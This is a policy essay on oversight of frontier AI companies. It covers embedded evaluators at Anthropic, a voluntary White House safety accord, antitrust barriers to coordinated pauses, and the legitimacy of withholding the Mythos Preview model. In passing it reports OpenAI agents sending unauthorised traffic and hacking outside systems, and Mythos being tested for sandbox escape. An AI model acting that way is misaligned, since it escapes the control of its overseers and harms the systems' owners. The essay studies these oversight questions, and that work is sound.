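### What embedded evaluators see

Outside testers have usually depended on what the company chose to show them. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the nonprofit METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. Readers of such a review still have to trust the company about whatever it left out of the report. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*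 (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that even in Anthropic's own publications, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

An embedded evaluator can look for what the company left out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. Talking to employees may matter most. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An embedded evaluator might have heard about those warnings, which a test of the finished model would not have revealed.

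In October, Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. They have roughly the same tools as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

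METR reports to the public under terms that Сизов (2026) describes in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

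### METR's first results

METR published two assessments on 5 November based on extensive access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR was therefore willing to publish a doubt that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private.

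METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR reported that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it.

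For these assessments, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is far broader than the categories it described in October. It had a serious reason, since teaching competitors how Anthropic had automated its research could speed up the race the report was meant to slow. But readers cannot check METR's reasoning without the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment where they previously had to trust Anthropic's. That is an improvement because METR does not sell the models, but it makes METR's independence and skill very important.

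The science of testing AI models is also immature. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts remained about the tests and the field's independence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

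### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is accurate about access, because officials from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work full time on the largest American banks, reading internal records and questioning managers.

The comparison with bank supervisors breaks down because METR lacks their power. A bank can't send its supervisors home, and they can order it to stop an unsafe practice. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. METR cannot delay a training run or block a release. It can only publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Even legal power may not be enough if supervisors are slow to use it. After Silicon Valley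 Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its staff had found serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

AI evaluators do have one advantage over bank supervisors, who must keep most of their findings confidential. METR has no power of its own, but when it publishes its doubts, customers, investors and legislators can read them and put pressure on the company.

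Karpf also worries about evaluators' pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators who earn much less than the Anthropic employees they work beside to eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, somebody with a stake in the company will probably be paying them. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

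Anthropic partly agrees. It is paying Accenture to evaluate it, but it also says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture has another interest because the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help large firms adopt Claude. Anthropic set a standard in October that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but an Accenture team that works only on evaluating Anthropic may feel dependent on them.

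Bank supervision is a better model here than Amodei's comparison suggests. Compulsory fees from the banks it supervises largely fund the Comptroller's office, which is tolerable because a bank cannot withhold the fee or pick its examiner. AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the evaluators. They could do this without a new law, but a company could then stop paying.

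### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September the US government endorsed a form of outside inspection for the whole industry. President Trump signed the accord with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Pichai for Google, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to machines cleverer than people.

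The document is a page of text and a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should put in place four layers of control and audit:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
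- **An internal checking team.** Its members make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent party also assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

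None of these layers sets a condition for releasing a model, requires a company to hold one back, or limits how fast it builds the next. The outside evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended, a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe to sell. No layer gives the evaluator employee-level access or a right to publish. A company could comply by hiring an auditor and sending the report to a committee of its own directors, without the public learning anything.

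The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and said they were committed to them either way. They also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The companies that signed already followed several of the accord's practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

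Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord probably helps most by committing companies that had made no such promise to a public one that journalists and employees can hold them to. It does little for a company that wants to delay a dangerous model but fears a rival will sell one, because its rivals have promised only to check their controls.

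### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

A firmer promise could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn them without considering any justification. These usually include agreements to restrict output, meaning how much competitors produce or offer for sale.

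Suppose two companies each finish a model with the skills of Mythos Preview and agree to wait 90 days before selling it, so that hospitals and power companies can repair their software first. During that time, customers can't buy either model, and neither company faces pressure from the other to cut its price or hurry. This looks like two manufacturers agreeing to keep a new product off the market. If a court applied the *per se* rule, it would not consider the benefit to hospitals.

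The companies might do little better under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied that the Sherman Act assumes competition is good, so claiming that competition itself is dangerous is no defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers could approve joint action only by advising the company to risk years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow Washington's lead.

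A company that waits on its own does not break antitrust law, even if a rival notices and separately decides to wait too. Talking about it can be riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude through remarks its chief executive made on a public call with investors. "We will slow down if you do" is a similar invitation, although it concerns safety rather than prices. Asking the government to act is much safer, because antitrust law generally does not apply to attempts to persuade officials, even joint attempts by competitors.

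Fear of a lawsuit can also deter much milder cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) says companies may avoid projects such as joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources, even when those projects would clearly do good.

### Earlier designs for a coordinated pause

The best-developed scheme for a joint pause is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which predates Mythos by more than two years. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the capability and find ways to make it safe, and work resumes once the models meet agreed thresholds.

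Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause, and the legal risk rises with the strength of the companies' promise unless the law requires the pause. If each company pauses voluntarily under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. In another version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. If the law orders the pause, the companies are not conspiring because they are doing what the law requires.

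Felstead finds that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. A shared evaluator could also reveal one company's plans to another. If METR and its counterparts worked inside several rivals, they would need strict rules about what they pass on.

### Four ways around the antitrust problem

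| Route | Who has to act | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory safe harbour | Congress | Can rule out federal, state and private claims |
| Government-sponsored voluntary agreement | The president and the attorney general | A defence for conduct within the agreement |
| Advance opinion | The Justice Department | A statement of its own intentions; others can still sue |
| Third-party standards | An independent standards body | None automatic, but a lower risk if each company decides for itself |

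In 2015 Congress protected companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. A similar safe harbour could let developers jointly delay a model once an independent test showed a specified danger. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, especially one that made stopping compulsory, but also the least likely in the near term. He wrote that in June, and the midterm elections have since improved the chances of a statute.

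A voluntary agreement could come sooner. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, the president can sponsor agreements among competitors that help the national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But a joint delay would reduce production, which the law was mainly designed to increase. The president would also have to be willing to sponsor a slowdown, and Trump has resisted one.

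The accord does not fill this role, although President Trump signed it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials did not protect oil companies that had coordinated their purchases to raise prices. The signatories can probably meet to discuss safety standards without much antitrust risk, but Trump's signature would not protect them if they used the same meetings to agree on release dates.

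An advance opinion, which the Justice Department calls a business review letter, is the quickest route. Companies describe their plan, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge that plan. In the 90-day example, the letter would remove most of the fear of federal prosecution but would not stop a disappointed customer from suing. The department and the FTC have also opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when a court should weigh a safety pause under the rule of reason.

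Standards require the least government involvement. An independent body could publish a test for dangerous cyber skills, along with the safeguards a model should have before general release, and each company could decide separately whether to comply. Customers and insurers might then insist on compliance. Competitors have misused standards to exclude one another, so the body would need open procedures and members who do not all work for the largest developers. Standards are the easiest route to start, but they give a company no assurance that its rivals will wait.

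Felstead does not want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, with good reason. Amodei says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that developers would have time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. But antitrust law exists to stop groups of sellers from all slowing down without losing ground to one another. An exemption would be easier to justify if it covered only delays triggered by an outside test, ended on a fixed date, and did not extend to prices.

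### Whether the leader should design the restraint

Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they constrain it, though he believes Amodei is sincere. A joint slowdown would tend to keep companies in their current positions, which favors whoever is ahead. Requiring every company to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs would burden Anthropic the least. Karpf would prefer the government to lead, and he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who says the agency could already do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

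One reply is that people with no stake in Anthropic's lead also support parts of the plan. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) speaks for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks Amodei's approach falls well short but endorses compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Amodei has also asked for legislation that would bind his own company, and he would have little reason to do this if he planned to drop the rules when they became inconvenient.

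This answers the charge of bad faith better than the charge of bias. A leading company can sincerely favour a rule and still prefer the version that burdens it least. Most of that choice lies in who counts as independent, what evaluators may publish, and which capabilities trigger a delay. Anthropic currently decides these things for itself. Karpf's objection is therefore strongest against letting the company choose its evaluators and set its own redaction rules, and weaker against the idea of embedded evaluators. Letting someone else choose the evaluators would meet much of his objection.

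### Whether coordination in one country is enough

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about time. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If American companies slowed for longer than their lead, a Chinese developer would build the dangerous system first.

Even Amodei's more modest aim of gaining a year or two is hard to reach within one country. Bengio estimated that China was only about six months behind, so a purely American slowdown could use up the lead before gaining that much time. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China, which might lengthen the lead, and seeking agreements with Beijing as the third step of his plan.

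In November, Amodei proposed a domestic rule requiring companies to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain. He welcomes the measure but would make the wait longer.

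Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

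The disagreement depends heavily on how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. Coordination among American companies, with a modest extension of the American lead, might provide enough time if the work takes a year or two. If it takes many years, only an agreement that includes China can provide enough time. Domestic coordination could still help bring about that agreement, since China is unlikely to admit inspectors to its laboratories if American companies have never admitted any to theirs.

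## Whether a company's decision can be legitimate and held to account

Vetoes and joint agreements are mostly still proposals. In April 2026 Anthropic decided alone, and people who agree that it chose well still disagree about whether it had any right to choose for others. Political theorists have developed standards for such questions, usually for governments and international bodies, and these can be applied to a company with some care.

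### What legitimacy and accountability require

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. A poll could establish only the first. They use "rule" to mean making rules and attaching penalties or benefits to them so that people comply. If an institution has the right to rule, people have a reason to accept its decisions, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they dislike a particular one. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has this kind of reason to follow a rule that seems silly.

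Legitimacy is a less demanding standard than justice. People disagree so much about justice that if they supported only institutions they considered fully just, they would rarely support the same one. But a legitimate institution must be more than useful, since an institution can serve someone's interests without having the right to give orders.

Buchanan and Keohane propose three main tests of legitimacy. The institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better. And its conduct must broadly match the procedures and goals it has announced, which they call integrity. Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution passes these tests, so it must also justify its more controversial decisions in public and let critics challenge the standards by which it is judged. If it keeps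 refusing to release the information outsiders need to judge it, they presume that it is illegitimate.

They had in mind bodies that states create and join, such as the World Trade Organization. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that whether private bodies must meet the same requirements depends on the communities that have to accept a body's authority and on the norms around it. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. The United States has a strong government, but in April it had no procedure for a decision like Anthropic's, so the adapted standard could plausibly apply.

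Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. But if no consequences are possible, the actor is only supplying information. Publishing a long document does not by itself make anyone accountable, because nobody in particular has the job of questioning it.

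An institution can be highly accountable and still lack legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its largest donors rather than to the people its decisions affect. A company that answers only to its shareholders has the same problem.

### Declining to sell and choosing whom to defend

On 7 April Anthropic declined to put Mythos Preview on general sale and chose about 50 organisations to use it first. Declining to sell hardly counts as ruling in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, because it imposes no rule on anyone. Anthropic knew of flaws in other people's software, and shelving the model without telling anyone about them would have been hard to defend. But it reported the flaws, and the ordinary right not to sell covers most of the rest of its decision.

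Choosing whom to defend comes closer to governing, because Anthropic set the conditions for access and gave a valuable benefit to those who met them. Partners got more than early access. According to its system card, Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not block their requests, whereas it planned to block the most dangerous uses in any public model with strong cyber skills. Its choice of partners also affected which software would be fixed first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* points out that Anthropic will miss things, and that if one of them is in software that runs a hospital, the harm will fall on "people who never had a say".

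In April, an organisation that Anthropic left out had few places to find a comparable tool, and the organisation's own customers shared the risk. Both facts strengthen the case for demanding that Anthropic explain its choices publicly. Every supplier with a scarce product picks its customers, usually without this demand. A burglar-alarm company with a waiting list does not publish its reasons for installing one alarm before another, but its customers can go elsewhere and the order of installation rarely matters to anyone else. The case for demanding public reasons from Anthropic therefore weakens as other suppliers appear.

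People can also easily demand too much of a company. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assuming that an institution has a duty to do something merely because it could and nobody else will. Anthropic did not owe every hospital a copy of Mythos just because it was the only company that had one. It is more defensible to claim that Anthropic owed hospitals an explanation of what criteria it used, when it would reconsider, and how to request access. Explaining this would have taken little effort and revealed no flaws.

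### The published case for withholding Mythos

Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model it withheld. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the company's first system card for a model without a commercial release. The card's section on the release decision gives the reason for withholding the model, but uses "we" throughout instead of naming who decided. A Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment. But Anthropic also says that its scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model, so readers cannot tell whether that officer made the decision, who argued against it, or what alternatives the company considered.

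The evidence of danger is better, partly because Anthropic included results that made the model look less formidable, which a company interested only in advertising would probably have left out. Outside testers, whom the card does not name, found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. But the simulated networks had weak security and nobody defending them. The model failed against a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs). In the Firefox test, nearly every successful exploit relied on the same two bugs.

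The figure that made headlines had less support. Anthropic said when it announced Project Glasswing that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile commentary, points out that the card's seven pages on cybersecurity give no count of zero-days and no false-alarm rate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that Anthropic extrapolated the figure from 198 reports that people had checked.

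The contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings, but that figure doesn't show how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. Schneier on Security adds that when researchers tested similar models, the ones that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent bugs in correct code.

Anthropic has since supplied some of what was missing. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that about nine in ten of the flaws people had checked by May were real, but that outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of 23,019 candidates. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious, so the reviewed ones are not a random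 sample. The November figures also include flaws found by other Claude models, and they count a real bug as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it.

The severity ratings were less reliable. By May, reviewers had judged only about 62% of the flaws the model rated high or critical to be that serious. April's 89% figure is a different measure, but anyone who relied on it would have expected a better result.

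These gaps leave more doubt about the model's value to defenders than about its danger. An attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, so a false alarm wastes only some computing time, but can take up a volunteer maintainer's afternoon. Several outsiders also confirmed that the model was unusually capable, including the British AI Security Institute in April. In its May update, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview came first on two new academic tests of exploit writing. It also reported that Mozilla, while testing the model, had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic controlled Mozilla's access to the model, but Mozilla had little reason to spend its engineers' time on bugs that weren't real.

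The published evidence gave reasonably good support for withholding the model, but much less for the choice of partners. Anthropic said it wanted organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not explain how it chose among the thousands that fit that description.

### The dispute over a missed deadline

The integrity test is whether an institution follows its own procedures, and some critics think Anthropic did not. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* examines the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in March. When Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those it had already assessed, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk assessment. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public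 models.

The discussion of Mythos appeared on 7 April, after Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks and many of the launch partners had been using it for several. The post argues that giving the partners access was already a public deployment, and that Anthropic therefore published the discussion late. Anthropic seemed to count the wider access announced on 7 April as a public deployment. The post argues that there is no principled reason to count that but not the earlier access, given how much of the internet the first partners ran.

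A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, which they couldn't do even on 7 April. On that reading, the deadline Anthropic met did not yet apply. Others answered that the system card cites this rule when explaining how Anthropic assessed Mythos. The commenter's reading is closer to ordinary English, but the card gives critics good reason to think that Anthropic had read its rule differently.

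The rule about internal use is harder to apply. Anthropic judged the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", without saying whether the increase was significant. The 30 days also start only when Anthropic determines that a model qualifies, and the policy set no deadline for determining this, so a company could avoid the duty by not deciding.

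A delay of a few weeks probably harmed nobody. The post's writer doubts that it matters much for the largest risks, but thinks that a company that struggles with a checklist may also struggle with harder judgements under pressure. The more serious problem is that Anthropic wrote the rule, applied it and interpreted it. The scaling policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has a separate framework for its legal duties, so no court or regulator was likely to decide which reading was right.

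### Who could question the decision

Several bodies could have questioned Anthropic's decision in April, but few had the power to act on its answers. The directors could overrule management, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace some directors, but both are part of the company's own structure. American officials discussed the model with Anthropic and could have used export-control powers, though no law required the company to justify its choice to them. The outside testers could report on the model's capabilities, but Anthropic had not asked them to approve its plan. In the risk discussion of 7 April, Anthropic promised to ask internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate, which gave them no say over the decision itself.

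The public can also pass judgement, and sometimes this changes what a company does. Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden limits visible after a day of criticism. Other critics have had less success. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Under Bovens's definition, protesters would count as a forum only if Anthropic were obliged to answer them.

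Organisations without access had little recourse. Open-source maintainers could apply from the first day through an existing programme, but the announcement offered no route for a regional bank or a maker of medical devices. Since October, anyone who qualifies can apply to one of the three tiers, and a rejected applicant can try again after a week. That is an improvement, but the same company considers the new application, and nobody else can rule that its decision was wrong.

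By Buchanan and Keohane's tests, Anthropic's position was strongest in April and has weakened since. It committed no obvious injustice, and it compared well with the feasible alternatives because no other body was ready to do the job. Anthropic wrote that an independent body might be a better home for the work "in the medium term". Eight months later it still runs the programme, although the US government now helps to review applications to the highest tier. The longer a company holds a power that it says someone else should have, the more it needs to show that it is helping to build the alternative.

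### Commercial motives

Sceptics have suggested that safety was a convenient explanation for a decision Anthropic would have made anyway, perhaps because it lacked the computing power to serve a large and expensive model to everyone. Anthropic was certainly buying a lot of computing power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that the company entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. But a company that was only short of capacity could have raised its price or started a waiting list. It would not have needed to restrict customers to security work or offer up to $100 million in free usage. A shortage may have made the decision easier without being the reason for it.

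Publicity is a more plausible motive, because calling a product too dangerous to sell is very effective advertising. Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch. Anthropic did profit from the attention, and nine weeks later it sold a safeguarded model of the same class to the public. But it would have acted much the same whether it wanted to build up demand or needed the nine weeks to build safeguards.

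9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) notes that Anthropic promised a wider release a day after announcing plans to go public. A company about to sell shares has a reason to hold back a dangerous model, because it wants to look responsible, and a reason to release it, because it wants growing revenue. If the stock market listing would explain either decision equally well, it does little to explain the one Anthropic made.

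After Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model, its shares rose roughly 7% at the market open, according to Nolan. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that it reduced the chance of an expensive accident. Weekend rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption may also have affected the price. We can't tell from the rise why Amodei ordered the delay, but it does weaken the delay as evidence of self-sacrifice, because even a purely selfish company would show restraint if investors rewarded it.

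Better evidence would come from documents written before the decision. Capacity forecasts and pricing plans from March would show whether Anthropic could have served the model to the public, and meeting minutes would show whether anyone had proposed it. It would also help to know what conditions the company had set for a release, and whether it kept to them when a release became profitable. The strongest test would be a case in which caution clearly conflicts with profit, such as Anthropic holding back a capability for months while a rival sold it. An inspector could read the documents now, but the public would have to wait for such a case.

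A selfish motive would not make the decision wrong. If Mythos was dangerous, withholding it made the public safer, whatever Anthropic's executives intended. Motives matter more for predicting what the executives will do next time, and therefore for deciding how much discretion to leave them.

### The bird flu papers of 2011

Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011. Ron Fouchier, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each found a way to make a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from person to person. The results could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but they could also help someone make a dangerous virus.

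Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board consisted mainly of scientists and other experts from outside government. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the methods and mutations needed to repeat the work. It had no power to compel them, but both journals held the papers back while governments looked for a way to share the details with people who needed them.

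Nobody found a workable way to do that. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting of 22 people, most of them flu researchers, favoured publishing in full after a delay. The board met again in March to consider revised papers and new information, including Fouchier's clarification that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had believed. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the government had arranged the second meeting to produce the result it wanted.

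The process had serious faults. The review began only after the experiments were finished, and the board advised a single government about a danger to everyone. The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper abroad. Still, people who had not done the research and did not own the journals examined the work, gave public reasons for restricting it, and changed their minds within about four months. It was also public that six members had voted no.

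Anthropic's decision had no equivalent of that second vote. The company reconsidered by itself and announced the result. It could give selected users access to Mythos and withdraw it later, whereas a journal can't take back a published method. That makes selective access more practical for an AI model than it was for the flu papers. It also means somebody must keep deciding who gets access, so outside review would have to continue as long as the restriction did.

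### A named decision, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to build such review into a company. They argue that organisations lose control of AI gradually, by delegating decisions until nobody can say no. They say real control requires people who can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, and who are held accountable if they fail to. They ask companies to say publicly who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

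Their first measure is to make a named person responsible for every consequential decision and to record the decision before anyone acts on it. The record shows who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether the decision could still be undone, and, later, what happened. A supervisor reads the full record. The public reads a summary that names the person who decided and anyone who overrode a warning, but keeps the people who objected anonymous so that junior staff can speak up safely.

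A rule like this could make executives timid, just as surgeons may refuse the sickest patients when the public judges them by their death rates. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want anyone who later reviews a decision to assess whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, rather than whether the decision turned out well. They admit that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

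The supervisor would have more power than the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic has admitted, who can publish but cannot stop anything. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor's team, which would work inside the company. A concern would go first to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions:

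- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents work outside an isolated environment.

For each new generation of models, the company would also publish how long it took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team took to complete a review that the team had defined in advance. A review need not take less time than training, and a quick review may be better than a slow one. The figures are meant to show whether a company is starting its next model before anyone has resolved the serious questions about the last. Each company would state beforehand which checks it must finish before going further.

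Anthropic's 24-hour internal review of Mythos gives a rough idea of how long a check takes, but its own employees ran that review, and it was only the start of the testing. Anthropic admits in the system card that late in its evaluation it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, a delay long enough to train and release another model.

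A company could publish its decision records and checking times next week without anyone's permission. Giving an outsider the power to stop the company would take a contract, and making that power last would take a law, because the company could withdraw from the contract if a stop were expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues disclose a commercial interest, since three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review. Their main evidence is a list of fifty older practices, from football referees to flight recorders, which shows that the idea is familiar but not that it would work for AI. Still, a decision record would take little effort to produce, and readers could have used one to answer several questions that the Mythos system card left open.

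### Whether to review refusals as well

All three actions on the supervisor's list are ways of going ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone to record and review the supervisor's decisions not to act, because bank supervisors have often failed by never using the powers they had. They do not propose the same for a company's decision not to release a model.

The difference makes sense because a company that wrongly withholds a model can still release it later, while a wrong release may be impossible to undo. A power to force a release could also put a dangerous model on sale over the objections of the people who know it best, and it would override the ordinary right not to sell.

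But withholding a model can harm people who need it to defend themselves. If attackers break into a hospital in the meantime, a later release will not help its patients. A supervisor that reviews only releases will also tend to become too cautious, because people will remember a dangerous model it let through but hardly notice the flaws a withheld model could have found. Drug regulators have long faced this criticism.

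A supervisor could review refusals without being able to force a release. The company would record why it was withholding the model, who would get access and by what criteria, and when it would reconsider. The supervisor could publish its disagreement or send the decision back for new reasons, as courts often do with government agencies. A complete refusal would need only a brief check, mainly to confirm that the company had warned people about flaws it already knew of. Selective access would deserve a closer look, because the company would be choosing whom to protect and might favour its own customers.

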